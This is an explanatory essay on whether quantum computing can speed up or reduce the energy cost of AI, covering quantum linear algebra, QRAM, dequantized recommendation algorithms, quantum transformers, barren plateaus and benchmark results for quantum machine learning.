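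Dzurak's argument starts from a difference in power use. The largest AI data centres need around a gigawatt each. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Quantumcomputer verbruikt minder dan 20 kilowatt en moet AI-datacenters zuiniger maken* (2026), Diraq's machine in Sydney uses less than 20 kilowatts, and the company expects its large model to need a few hundred. Dzurak says future AI systems will use so much energy partly because they solve a class of problems better suited to quantum computers. He thinks quantum machines could take over a good part of AI's calculations within five years.

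But a low power rating saves energy only if the machine does the same work in a comparable time. The one in Sydney has eight qubits, whose state consists of 256 amplitudes. A phone can easily keep track of that many, so the machine currently uses 20 kilowatts for calculations that need almost no power. The field test shows that such a cabinet can run next to ordinary servers, but not that AI would use less energy.

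Diraq plans to have 150,000 physical qubits in 2029 and two million on one chip in 2031. If each logical qubit takes a thousand physical qubits, a typical assumption, the 2031 chip would have 2,000 logical qubits. By Holevo's limit, those can carry at most 2,000 bits of retrievable information, about as much as a paragraph of text. The quantum computer would have to read a language model's billions of weights from classical memory.

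By a rough calculation, the large quantum computer would save energy only on tasks for which it needs at least 300 million times fewer operations than an AI chip. A chip that draws a kilowatt and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses about 10⁻¹² joules per operation. If the quantum computer draws 300 kilowatts and performs a thousand error-corrected operations at once, a million times a second (a generous assumption), each operation uses 3 × 10⁻⁴ joules, about 300 million times as much. The actual reduction would have to be even larger, because a single multiplication takes many quantum operations.

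Some tasks may well meet that standard, especially the simulation of molecules, where the amount of classical computation needed can grow exponentially. Diraq itself mentions chemistry, drugs and materials when describing the uses of its computers, and says that they "won't replace today's computers but work alongside them". It is also one of six companies in the third round of a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, to test whether a quantum computer could be worth its cost by 2033. Success in chemistry would be valuable, but it wouldn't reduce the electricity used to train and run language models. To show that quantum computers could reduce it, Dzurak would need to name a quantum algorithm that replaces the models' matrix multiplications.

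### Why exponential savings need structure

A square-root saving is thus too small to support the argument, but an exponential one would easily make up for slow and expensive quantum operations. Shor's algorithm achieves an exponential saving because the problem it solves has a hidden pattern. The algorithm finds the period of a function, which is the distance after which the function's values repeat. Researchers long suspected that large savings always depend on some such structure, and a proof of one precise version of this idea appeared in November 2026.

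*The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) considers quantum algorithms that read a string of bits and answer yes or no. For each string, the algorithm answers yes with some probability. Robert Beals, de Wolf and colleagues had already shown that if the algorithm makes T queries, this probability is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most 2T, meaning that no term multiplies more than 2T bits together.

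To measure how strongly the probability depends on each bit, Aaronson and Ambainis defined a bit's influence as the average squared change in the probability when that bit flips. For instance, if the algorithm reports the first bit, that bit has influence 1 and the others have influence 0. They conjectured that if a polynomial always stays between 0 and 1, has a low degree, and varies noticeably from one string to another, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence.

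If that is true, a classical program can imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the resulting polynomial until the unread bits hardly affect its value. For most strings, it won't have to read many bits.

The low-degree condition is essential. Suppose a million people (plus one, to avoid ties) vote at random. A single vote changes the majority in fewer than one case in a thousand, and its influence shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because a polynomial that gives the exact majority has a very high degree, and no quantum algorithm could find the majority with a few queries.

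The conjecture goes back to a 2008 lecture by Aaronson. Two mathematicians announced a proof in 2019 but later withdrew it. In August 2026, *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* reported that despite almost two decades of effort, the best general result still allowed the largest influence to shrink exponentially as the degree grows.

The successful proof of this limit on quantum computers came from an AI system running on classical chips. David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence chose the problem and built the system, in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) reports that they wrote the first complete proof on the third day. Lean has checked it. Four theorists at MIT and Stanford then worked through the argument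 and published a shorter account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

The proof uses certificates, which are sets of bits that are each enough to settle the answer. If the question is whether a string contains a 1, any single 1 is a certificate, but if every bit is 0, the certificate has to include them all. The proof uses a more flexible kind, which spreads weights over the bits so that any set of flips that changes the probability by some amount has at least that much total weight. Agarwal and Ben-David showed that a polynomial of degree d has such a certificate at every string, with a total weight of at most a constant times d². The new part is an inequality showing that any function whose certificates have such low total weight must have an influential bit. Blanc and colleagues point out that the low degree matters only for bounding the certificates'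 weight.

The result is explicit. If the polynomial has variance v and degree d, some bit has influence of at least (v/d)⁷. It follows that a classical program can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of saying yes to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of strings, with at most

(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸)

reads. Doubling the number of quantum queries therefore multiplies this limit by 256, whereas an exponential saving would require the number of classical reads to grow much faster than any such fixed power. In practice the limit is far too generous to be useful. For ten quantum queries, an error of 0.1 and nine strings out of ten, it comes to more than 10³⁴ reads. The theorem thus leaves room for large savings, including Grover's, as long as they aren't exponential.

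The theorem also counts only reads. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, stresses that it sets no general limit on total computing time. The classical program in the argument needs few reads, but working out which bit has the most influence could take exponentially long. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had already found a search problem that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer reads on completely random data. Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, acknowledges that he and Ambainis hadn't considered problems of that kind.

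The photographs and sentences that AI systems learn from are full of regularities and make up a minuscule fraction of all possible strings of bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a quantum computer processing them with exponentially fewer reads. But not every regularity helps. Orzel describes the promising cases as questions about collective properties, such as the factors of a large number. The period that Shor's algorithm finds is a property of a whole sequence of values and is hard to detect from a few of them. A classical network can pick up edges in a photograph and grammar in a sentence much more easily.

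A network trained to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, gives an answer for every possible arrangement of pixels, including pure static. Beals and colleagues proved that when a question has a definite answer on every input, a quantum computer that must be reliable on all inputs can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the input than a classical one. An exponential saving would be possible only if the quantum computer needed to be right just about the pictures people actually take, and if those pictures had a hidden structure that a quantum algorithm can exploit and a classical one can't.

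## Quantum linear algebra and the recommendation algorithm

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to linear algebra, and quantum computers have an exponential speed-up for some linear algebra problems. Much of the work in this area builds on *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008). Engineers solve linear systems to calculate how heat flows or bridges bend, and statisticians solve them to fit curves to data.

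A linear system has the form Ax = b. A is a known table of numbers, or matrix, b is a known list, and x is the list to find. A small example is

¾x₁ + ¼x₂ = 1
¼x₁ + ¾x₂ = 0

which has the solution x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = −0.5.

### How the algorithm works

A symmetric matrix like this one has eigenvectors, which are lists that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Here A leaves (1, 1) unchanged and halves (1, −1), so the eigenvalues are 1 and ½. The list b = (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). To solve the system, you divide each part by its eigenvalue, which gives half of (1, 1) plus the whole of (1, −1), or (1.5, −0.5).

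The quantum algorithm does the same with amplitudes:

1. Load b, so that its entries become the amplitudes of a quantum state. A billion entries fit into 30 qubits. The example needs one qubit, with amplitudes 1 and 0.
2. Let the qubits evolve in a way that A controls. Each eigenvector's part of b then rotates at a speed set by its eigenvalue. A routine called phase estimation converts the speeds into numbers and writes them into extra qubits, so each part of b now carries its own eigenvalue.
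3. Take one more qubit and rotate it so that its amplitude for 1 is C divided by the eigenvalue. The constant C keeps this amplitude from exceeding 1. With C = ½, the part with eigenvalue 1 gets ½, and the part with eigenvalue ½ gets 1.
4. Run step 2 backwards to clear the eigenvalues.
5. Measure the qubit from step 3. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the remaining qubits are proportional to x. In the example this happens five times in eight, and the amplitudes are then in the ratio 3 to −1. If the result is 0, start again.

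If A isn't symmetric, the algorithm works with a symmetric matrix twice the size that contains A.

### What the speed-up depends on

Harrow and colleagues compare their algorithm with the conjugate gradient method, a good classical method that improves a guess each time it multiplies by A. Leaving out constant factors, the running times are

quantum: log(N) × s² × κ² / ε
classical: N × s × √κ × log(1/ε)

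N is the number of equations. The sparsity s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring signs, and ε is the allowed error. The classical formula assumes all eigenvalues are positive; otherwise √κ becomes κ.

Doubling N doubles the classical time but barely changes the quantum time. The other quantities can easily cancel this advantage, however. For a billion equations with ten non-zero entries per row and an error of 1%, the formulas give:

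| Condition number | Quantum steps | Classical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹² |

In the first row, the quantum computer takes about 200 times fewer steps than the classical machine, but that wouldn't make up for how slow error-corrected operations are. In the second row, it takes more steps.

Large condition numbers are common. If an engineer calculates the temperature at N points along a rod, the condition number is about 0.4N², or 4 × 10¹¹ for a million points, and the quantum algorithm's running time grows with the square of that. A laptop can solve these particular equations in a few million steps by working from one end of the rod to the other. Some systems can be converted into equivalent ones with smaller condition numbers, but Harrow and colleagues showed that no quantum algorithm is likely to have a running time that grows more slowly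 than the condition number.

Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*, reduced the running time's dependence on the error ε from 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). This improvement applies only to preparing the state, and estimating a property of x to high accuracy still takes many runs.

The output is the most serious limitation for many uses. A measurement returns the position of one entry, with a probability proportional to the entry's squared size. In the example, it returns position 1 nine times out of ten. Learning all N entries takes at least N runs, which removes the exponential advantage. The algorithm is therefore useful only for finding a summary, such as the total weight of some of the entries or whether two systems have similar solutions. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010)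 gives the example of a solution in which every entry is 1 or −1, where the state can be used to estimate what fraction are −1. *Quantum algorithms* (2015) stresses that the related methods for fitting data and for machine learning have the same restriction, since they also start and end with a quantum state.

Still, the speed-up is real for suitable problems. Harrow and colleagues showed how to write any quantum computation as a linear system. The solution contains the state of the qubits after each gate, and sampling from it gives the computation's final result at least one time in ten. The matrix is very sparse, and its condition number grows only in proportion to the number of gates. A classical program that matched the quantum algorithm's speed on all such systems could therefore efficiently simulate any quantum computer, including one running Shor's factoring algorithm.

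In these systems, a short list of gates determines every entry of the matrix, so the computer can calculate entries as it needs them. Photographs and customer records don't follow from a short list of rules, so a quantum computer has to load them from memory. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) name data loading and condition numbers as typical reasons why speed-ups in linear algebra shrink in practice. They also write that many real problems "do not appear sufficiently quantum shaped".

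### A memory for quantum computers

Quantum random access memory, or QRAM, is the proposed solution. An ordinary memory receives one address and returns the entry stored there. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) explains that QRAM would receive a combination of addresses and return the same combination with each address paired with its entry. A common design is a tree of switches, in which each bit of the address sends the signal left or right. A trillion entries need only 40 levels, so access could be fast.

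But a tree with a trillion entries has about a trillion switches. An ordinary memory uses only the switches along one path. In QRAM the signal may travel along every path at once, so all the switches have to work every time.

This leads to an objection that *QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) develops in detail. In most quantum hardware, a gate is an operation that outside electronics perform on a qubit, for example with a laser pulse, rather than a component that a signal passes through. Correcting the qubit's errors takes further classical processing. A QRAM that works this way, called active, would need classical processors in proportion to its number of entries, and those processors could solve the problem themselves.

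If a matrix has a million rows and a million columns, and each of a trillion small processors holds one entry, the processors can all multiply their entries by the matching numbers in the list at the same time. They then add the results in pairs, which takes 20 rounds for a row of a million. This is about as fast as sending one signal through 40 levels of switches. In general, a calculation that takes k such multiplications also takes at least k memory accesses on a quantum computer, so the quantum computer has no advantage. Jaques and Rattew found an exception for sparse matrices, but only if long wires are costly and signals cross them instantly, which they consider the least realistic of their scenarios.

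A passive QRAM would avoid the objection because signals would travel through it without outside control, as light does through a set of mirrors. But this would also rule out active error correction, so each part would have to be almost perfect, and the device would still have to work with the error-corrected qubits in the rest of the computer. Jaques and Rattew examined the existing proposals and found at least one shortcoming in each.

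The dispute isn't over. The 2021 introduction for statisticians mentions work by Hann and colleagues suggesting that QRAM tolerates errors better than critics had thought. Rattew co-wrote the critique, but *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent design by Dalzell and colleagues as a promising answer to many of the critique's points. Huang and colleagues, however, say in a 2026 paper that the best known fault-tolerant scheme still generally needs resources proportional to the number of entries. Small quantum memories are less controversial. Detailed plans for factoring and chemistry already include tables of between about 30,000 and 30 million bits, and they count all the resources needed for each access. Streaming the data through the quantum computer is one way to avoid needing a large quantum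 memory.

### The recommendation problem

Recommending products seemed to avoid both the input and output problems. A shop can update its memory as each rating arrives, so it doesn't have to load all the ratings at once. It also needs only one good suggestion, which a single measurement can supply.

In *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (2016), Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm that recommends products using a table of ratings with m customers and n products. They assumed that customers fall into a few types, so that a small number k of patterns explains most of the table. Such a table is close to a low-rank matrix. The algorithm loads one customer's ratings, keeps the part that fits the main patterns, and measures the result. The measurement returns a product, usually one with a high predicted rating. The running time grows as a power of k but only with the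 logarithm of the table's size, whereas the running time of the best classical methods then available grew with the size itself.

The quantum recommendation algorithm was one of the most convincing examples of an exponential speed-up for machine learning. *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) called it significant, but added that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't do the same.

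Ewin Tang tried to find such an argument and failed. Instead, *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) presented a classical method whose running time also grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. Tang got the idea by asking how Kerenidis and Prakash load their data. Preparing a quantum state from an arbitrary list of n numbers takes at least about √n steps, even for a computer that can query the list in superposition. Kerenidis and Prakash avoid this by storing the ratings in a special data structure, which a classical program can also use.

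### A worked example

Suppose three customers have rated some of four films out of ten, with 0 for a film they haven't rated:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 100 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 25 |

The data structure stores the squared ratings in a tree. The bottom of Ben's tree holds 64, 16, 16 and 4 for films A, B, C and D. Above those are the sums, 80 for A and B and 20 for C and D, and the total of 100 is at the top. A quantum computer uses these numbers to prepare a state with amplitudes 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A classical program can use them to pick a film at random. It takes the A and B branch with probability 80/100 and then film A with probability 64/80, so it picks film A 64% of the time. Measuring the quantum state gives film A equally often.

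Another tree, built from the sums of squares, lets the program pick a customer in the same way. It picks Ben with probability 2/3 and Ann or Cleo with probability 1/6 each. With only one pattern, a recommendation for Cleo works like this:

1. Pick a row. Five times in six it is Ann's or Ben's. Their ratings have the same proportions, so either row gives the pattern 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2.
2. Estimate how well Cleo's ratings match the pattern. The exact answer is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2. To estimate it without reading the whole row, pick one of Cleo's films in proportion to its squared rating, and multiply 25 by the film's number in the pattern divided by Cleo's rating. Film C comes up 36% of the time and gives 3.33, and film D comes up 64% of the time and gives 1.25. The average is 2.
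3. Multiply the pattern by 2 to predict Cleo's ratings, which gives 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Pick a film in proportion to the squares of these numbers. This recommends film A, which Cleo hasn't rated, 64% of the time.

The full algorithm picks many rows, then picks entries from them, and works out the main patterns from the resulting small table. The number of picks depends on the number of patterns and the accuracy required, but not on the number of customers or films. Large entries matter most in these calculations, and picking in proportion to squared size finds them without a search.

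Tang's first version was far too slow to use. Its running time grew roughly as k¹², where k is the number of patterns, so ten patterns meant a factor of a trillion. It also grew steeply with the required accuracy. Both the quantum and the classical algorithm assume that the shop knows a fixed fraction of all possible ratings, an assumption Tang calls impractical. But the classical algorithm is only polynomially slower than the quantum one, so the quantum speed-up isn't exponential. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) concludes that the apparent exponential advantage came entirely from the assumptions about the input.

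### Which speed-ups survived

Replacing a quantum algorithm with a classical one in this way is called dequantization. Tang and others soon extended it to principal component analysis (finding the main directions in which data vary), low-rank linear systems, and a general framework for applying functions to matrices. Huang and colleagues write that the 2008 algorithm inspired hundreds of others, and that many of its proposed practical applications turned out to offer only modest speed-ups.

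The amount of computation the sampling method needs depends on a number ρ, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries divided by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list. Roughly, ρ² counts the important patterns. If a few patterns explain the whole table, ρ is small and a few rows are enough to find them. A matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere is the opposite extreme. Each row is a separate pattern and gives no information about the others, so ρ² equals the number of rows.

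This explains why the original quantum algorithm for linear systems keeps its advantage over classical sampling. It needs a sparse matrix with a small condition number, and for such a matrix ρ² is at least N/κ², which is very large when N is. Classical sampling is then slow, but the quantum algorithm uses the sparsity directly and doesn't depend on ρ. Grønlund and Larsen have since proved an exponential gap between quantum and classical algorithms for certain sparse systems. The quantum advantage therefore remains for large matrices with few nonzero entries per row and no small set of dominant patterns. Some equations in physics have this form, but a table of ratings doesn't if customers fall into a few types.

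For dense matrices stored in QRAM, the remaining quantum advantage is now known quite precisely. If the condition number and accuracy are fixed, the quantum algorithms need about ρ queries, and improved versions of the classical method need about ρ⁴. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that no classical algorithm with this kind of sampling can do much better in the worst case. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof, and the JPMorganChase researchers then worked hard to understand, check and rewrite it.

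By Google's estimates, a fourth-power gap could be large enough to matter in practice. If ρ is 1,000, the quantum computer needs about a thousand queries, while the classical one may need nearly a trillion. But this comparison leaves out the work of building the memory for either machine. The hard matrices in the proof have about ρ² rows and columns, so with ρ = 1,000 someone first has to write about a trillion entries into the QRAM. That takes as many steps as the classical algorithm needs to read the whole matrix, so the quantum computer can be faster overall only if it uses the same matrix many times.

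### Quantum algorithms for transformers

A trained neural network is a matrix of that kind, because its weights stay the same while millions of people use it. This has encouraged researchers to design quantum versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each by a list of d numbers. Its central operation, attention, compares tokens with one another to determine which matter for predicting the next one. Comparing all N tokens in a text takes about N²d steps, but predicting one token with a single layer takes only about Nd + d².

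Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures*, designed quantum circuits for one such layer. They assume the model is already trained and its weights and input are available as block encodings. A block encoding is a quantum circuit that acts as a larger matrix, with the desired matrix, divided by a scaling factor, in one corner. If the scaling factors stay small, the number of times the algorithm uses the block encodings grows with d but only with the square of log N.

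The scaling factors probably won't stay small. If QRAM supplies the matrix, the factor is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Guo and colleagues measured this quantity for the input to several open-source language models and found that it grew as √N. Since the running time is proportional to this factor, the speedup on long texts would be closer to quadratic than exponential. *Towards Fault-Tolerant Quantum Deep Learning* (2024) proposes another design for attention layers, whose running time depends on similar quantities.

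Adding layers is also difficult because a quantum computer can't copy an unknown state. A classical chip stores each layer's results and reads them as often as the next layer needs. A quantum computer would have to prepare and measure each token's output many times, record the estimates, and load them again. An accuracy of 1% takes at least on the order of 10,000 runs per token per layer.

Rattew and colleagues found a way to run several layers without measuring in between, for a network that classifies images. If QRAM holds both the image and the weights, the running time contains the factor

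(log₂(√N/ε))^(2k+1)

for an input of N numbers, an error of ε and k layers. This grows very slowly with the size of the image but exponentially with the number of layers. For a million numbers and an error of 1%, the factor is about 1.3 million with two layers and 4 × 10²⁵ with ten. The reason is that quantum operations are linear while the layers of a neural network are not, so each layer has to run the previous one several times. The researchers suspect that this is unavoidable in general. Large language models have dozens of layers.

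They also prove a fourth-power speed-up when only the weights are in QRAM, and a square-root one without any QRAM. But these results concern an unusual network that multiplies every number in its input by every other. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain 3,072 numbers, the final layer in the fourth-power case would have about 90 trillion weights. The speed-ups are also measured against an exact classical calculation, although neural networks work well with approximate ones. The researchers argue that existing methods can't dequantize their result for the case with full QRAM, but a new classical method still could, as happened with the recommendation problem.

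*Quantum Attention by Overlap Interference* (2026) notes that some quantum versions of attention work only if the table of comparisons between tokens has a special structure. The paper's own design is a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, so it belongs with quantum neural networks. In simulations, it has learned to predict sequences.

The single-layer transformer and the image classifier both use weights already trained on classical chips, and neither includes a quantum method for training. If every assumption about memory and hardware held, a quantum computer would make an AI system more efficient to run, but only after classical machines had trained it.

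## Quantum neural networks

A quantum computer could also run its own kind of network instead of one trained on classical chips. A quantum neural network, also called a variational circuit, is a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, usually the angles of its gates. A classical computer tunes these settings until the circuit gives the right outputs. Because n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, a small circuit might represent patterns that would take an enormous classical network, but having so many amplitudes also makes the circuit hard to train.

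### How a circuit learns

One qubit is enough to show the method. Suppose the input is an angle of 30°, and the network has a single adjustable setting, which also happens to be 30°. A round of training goes like this:

1. Encode the input by rotating a qubit in state 0 by 30°.
2. Apply the adjustable gate, which rotates the qubit by another 30°, or 60° in total.
3. Measure the qubit, and count a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1. Over many runs, the average score is the cosine of the total angle, here 0.5.
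4. Estimate the gradient, which is how fast the average changes with the setting. To do this, run the circuit with the setting 90° higher and 90° lower, and halve the difference between the two averages. This gives −0.87 per radian. For gates of this kind the rule is exact, apart from measurement error.
5. Update the setting. If the right output for this input is −1, the average has to fall, so the classical computer increases the setting. A step of half the slope adds 25° and brings the average down to 0.09.

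Step 4 takes the most computation. The classical backward pass finds all the slopes efficiently by reusing intermediate results, but measuring a quantum circuit halfway through disturbs it, so the usual quantum method runs at least two extra circuits for every setting. Reaching 1% accuracy takes about 10,000 measurements per circuit. With a million settings and a million measurements a second, one update based on one example would take about five and a half hours.

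Special designs reduce the number of different circuits needed for training. In *Scalable On-Hardware Training of Quantum Neural Networks*, Mathur, Barkoutsos and colleagues (2026) arranged the gates in layers so that one small set of circuits gives all the slopes in a layer. For 128 qubits, this cuts the number of different circuits per update from 1,792 to 28.

### Barren plateaus

A more serious problem is that the slopes may be too small to measure. Training resembles walking downhill in a landscape where each position is a combination of settings and the height is the error. This landscape can be a barren plateau, which is almost flat nearly everywhere and gets exponentially flatter as the number of qubits grows.

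A simplified version of an example from Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing*, shows how this happens. Take n qubits, give each its own adjustable rotation, and multiply their scores of +1 or −1 together. The average result is

f = cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ

The slope with respect to θ₁ is the same product with −sin θ₁ in place of cos θ₁. Suppose training starts from random angles:

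1. Positive and negative slopes are equally likely, so the average slope is zero.
2. The square of a sine or cosine averages ½ over all angles. The slope is a product of n of them, so its variance, the average of its square, is 2⁻ⁿ.
3. A typical slope is the square root of that. For 50 qubits it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸.
4. The error of an average over N measurements is about 1/√N. To get the error down to the size of the slope, N must be about 2ⁿ, which is 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits.

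One usable estimate of one slope takes about 36 years at a million measurements a second. With far fewer measurements, each step changes the settings in a random direction. Classical networks can have tiny slopes too, but a chip calculates them directly instead of estimating them from 10¹⁵ repeated measurements.

The landscape has steep places, but random starting points are almost never near them. For f to be above 0.71 or below −0.71, all 50 angles must be within 45° of 0° or 180°. Fewer than one random choice in 10¹⁵ meets this condition.

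The circuit in the example has no entanglement, and its flatness comes from multiplying all the scores together. More often, the cause is a circuit that is too flexible. According to *Investigating and Mitigating Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Circuits* (2024), the variance of the slopes falls exponentially when a circuit with random settings behaves statistically like a completely random operation, as deep circuits of general-purpose gates do. Larocca and colleagues also list hardware noise and starting states with too much entanglement as causes. If noise has a 1% chance of scrambling all the qubits at each layer, only about 0.004% of the signal is left after 1,000 layers. Error correction could deal with the noise but not the other causes.

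### Why trainable circuits are often easy to simulate

Measuring only the first qubit removes the plateau in the example. The average is then cos θ₁, and its slope stays the same size however many qubits there are. But the other 49 qubits no longer affect the answer, and a pocket calculator can compute it. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, argue that most known ways of avoiding barren plateaus have a similar drawback.

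One example is a long row of qubits with a few layers of gates, each acting on two neighbours, and a measurement of a single qubit. With ten layers, only gates on the nearest 20 or so qubits can influence the result. Even if the row has 1,000 qubits, a classical program can ignore the rest and track about a million amplitudes. The circuit avoids a barren plateau because so few qubits affect the result, which is also why simulating it takes little computation.

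More generally, the quantities that determine the output stay within a set whose size grows only as a power of the number of qubits. Cerezo and colleagues looked at eleven families of circuits that researchers had proved free of barren plateaus, including circuits with built-in symmetries and quantum versions of image-recognition networks. They found such a set for every family, along with a classical way to simulate the training. If the input is a complicated quantum state, a quantum computer may have to measure it first. A classical computer can then do all the training without running the adjustable circuit on quantum hardware.

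This is strong evidence, but not a proof that covers all circuits. It applies to training in which the error is calculated from averages of measurements, and the simulation methods depend on a proof that the plateau is absent. Cerezo and colleagues give a counterexample based on cryptography, though they call it "highly contrived". A clever choice of starting settings might also lead to a steep region that nobody knows how to simulate. For some families of circuits, the simulation is reliable only for most settings near the start, and training could move outside those settings, although this didn't happen in standard tests of one such family.

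Two further exceptions matter more in practice. A simulation whose running time grows as a power of the number of qubits can still be too slow, so a quantum computer could have a smaller, polynomial advantage. A classical computer may also be able to calculate the averages needed for training but not to sample from the trained circuit.

### The best evidence for an advantage

*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) uses the exception about sampling. The model receives a string of bits and has to produce other strings with the right probabilities. Classical computers can train it efficiently because its circuit has few layers and its settings can be learned piece by piece, but generating new strings is hard. The researchers ran the model on a 68-qubit chip, using a mathematical shortcut to simulate a shallow circuit of 816 qubits.

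For comparison, they trained transformers and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the same examples. The classical models did well at small sizes but fell behind as the problem grew. However, the examples came from a quantum circuit of the same family as the quantum model, so the task was built to favour it. The researchers also don't expect a shallow circuit of 816 qubits to be beyond classical simulation. A classical program given the form of the circuit might therefore have done much better than a transformer that had to learn it from examples.

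Huang and colleagues used an earlier 67-qubit experiment, equivalent to a shallow circuit of 34,304 qubits, to study a case out of reach for classical computers. They calculate that about a million examples would be enough to learn the circuit's settings. In their comparison, the quantum computer generates better samples within seconds than the Frontier supercomputer could in about 18,000 years. This is good evidence that a trainable quantum model can be hard to imitate, though it combines a calculation about training with an older measurement of performance. They say it is still an open question how to make such a model useful, and suggest, as one step, adapting it to ordinary numbers so that it suits real data better.

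The same researchers also trained a quantum model to find a short equivalent of a long quantum circuit, using 20 qubits for a simulated physical system and 20 helper qubits. They proved that no efficient classical method can do this in general, unless classical computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. Here too, they had built the hidden short version into the test problem.

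The polynomial advantage has a proof behind it. Anschuetz and Gao (2024), in *Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning*, designed quantum networks that read a sequence one token at a time and avoid barren plateaus. They then constructed a sequence task that such a network, with a memory of n quantum units, can do without error. Any classical network that meets some mild smoothness conditions, including a transformer, needs at least

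(n choose k) − 1

neurons, where k is a whole number that depends on the design and "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. With n = 50 and k = 5, that is about 2.1 million neurons. An earlier design had achieved only a quadratic gap, as *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) notes.

This result needs no unproved assumption about what classical computers find hard, but it is purely theoretical, and Anschuetz and Gao chose the task to make the proof work. The saving in neurons comes from tokens whose meaning depends strongly on other tokens, so Anschuetz and Gao suggest that ambiguous language might be a natural application. Nobody has shown that real text has this property to the degree the proof requires. The sequences also need about as many tokens as the number of classical neurons saved, roughly two million in this example, and the quantum memory has to last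 for the whole sequence. A classical chip can easily run two million neurons, but it is hard to build 50 quantum units that stay reliable for that long.

*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) considers a different task, in which the data arrive as quantum states. Each state hides a yes-or-no function in the signs of its amplitudes, and the learner must determine whether the function gives the same answer for two inputs that differ by a certain pattern of bits. Given the pattern, a quantum computer can use interference to do this from a single copy of the state. The competing method must measure the states in a way fixed before the pattern is revealed, but can then use unlimited classical computing power.

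Danaci and colleagues simulated noisy circuits of up to 22 qubits and extrapolated to between 30 and 40. At 30 qubits, with one common type of noise affecting 10% of the input qubits, the rival would need at least a year, at a million measurements a second, to come within one percentage point of the quantum computer's accuracy. On the worst of the three devices they modelled, the gap often shrank to a few hours or disappeared.

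They call the task "contrived", and nobody had yet run the full comparison on hardware. The result is also weak evidence about barren plateaus, because the learner can get the pattern directly from the training labels instead of searching for it by following slopes. Adding classical chips wouldn't remove this advantage, since the competing method is short of measurements, not computing power. The advantage doesn't extend to text or photographs, which a classical computer can read as often as it needs to.

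### Benchmarks on ordinary tasks

On ordinary data, researchers have mostly compared small quantum models, simulated on classical computers, with small classical ones. Early published results favored the quantum models. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) reviewed 55 papers with "quantum machine learning" and "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% reported that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported the opposite.

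Selection alone could produce such a pattern. Bowles and colleagues simulated 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish the best. They assumed that quantum models score 0.55 on average and classical ones 0.65. The published quantum models averaged 0.74, so the worse method looked better without any misconduct.

"Better than classical? The subtle art of benchmarking quantum machine learning models" reports tests of 12 well-known quantum models on 160 datasets, using at most 18 simulated qubits. Standard classical models outperformed the quantum models overall. Removing the entanglement from a quantum model often left its performance unchanged or improved it, which suggests that quantum effects contributed little to performance. The quantum models did especially badly on the easiest task, separating two groups of points with a flat boundary.

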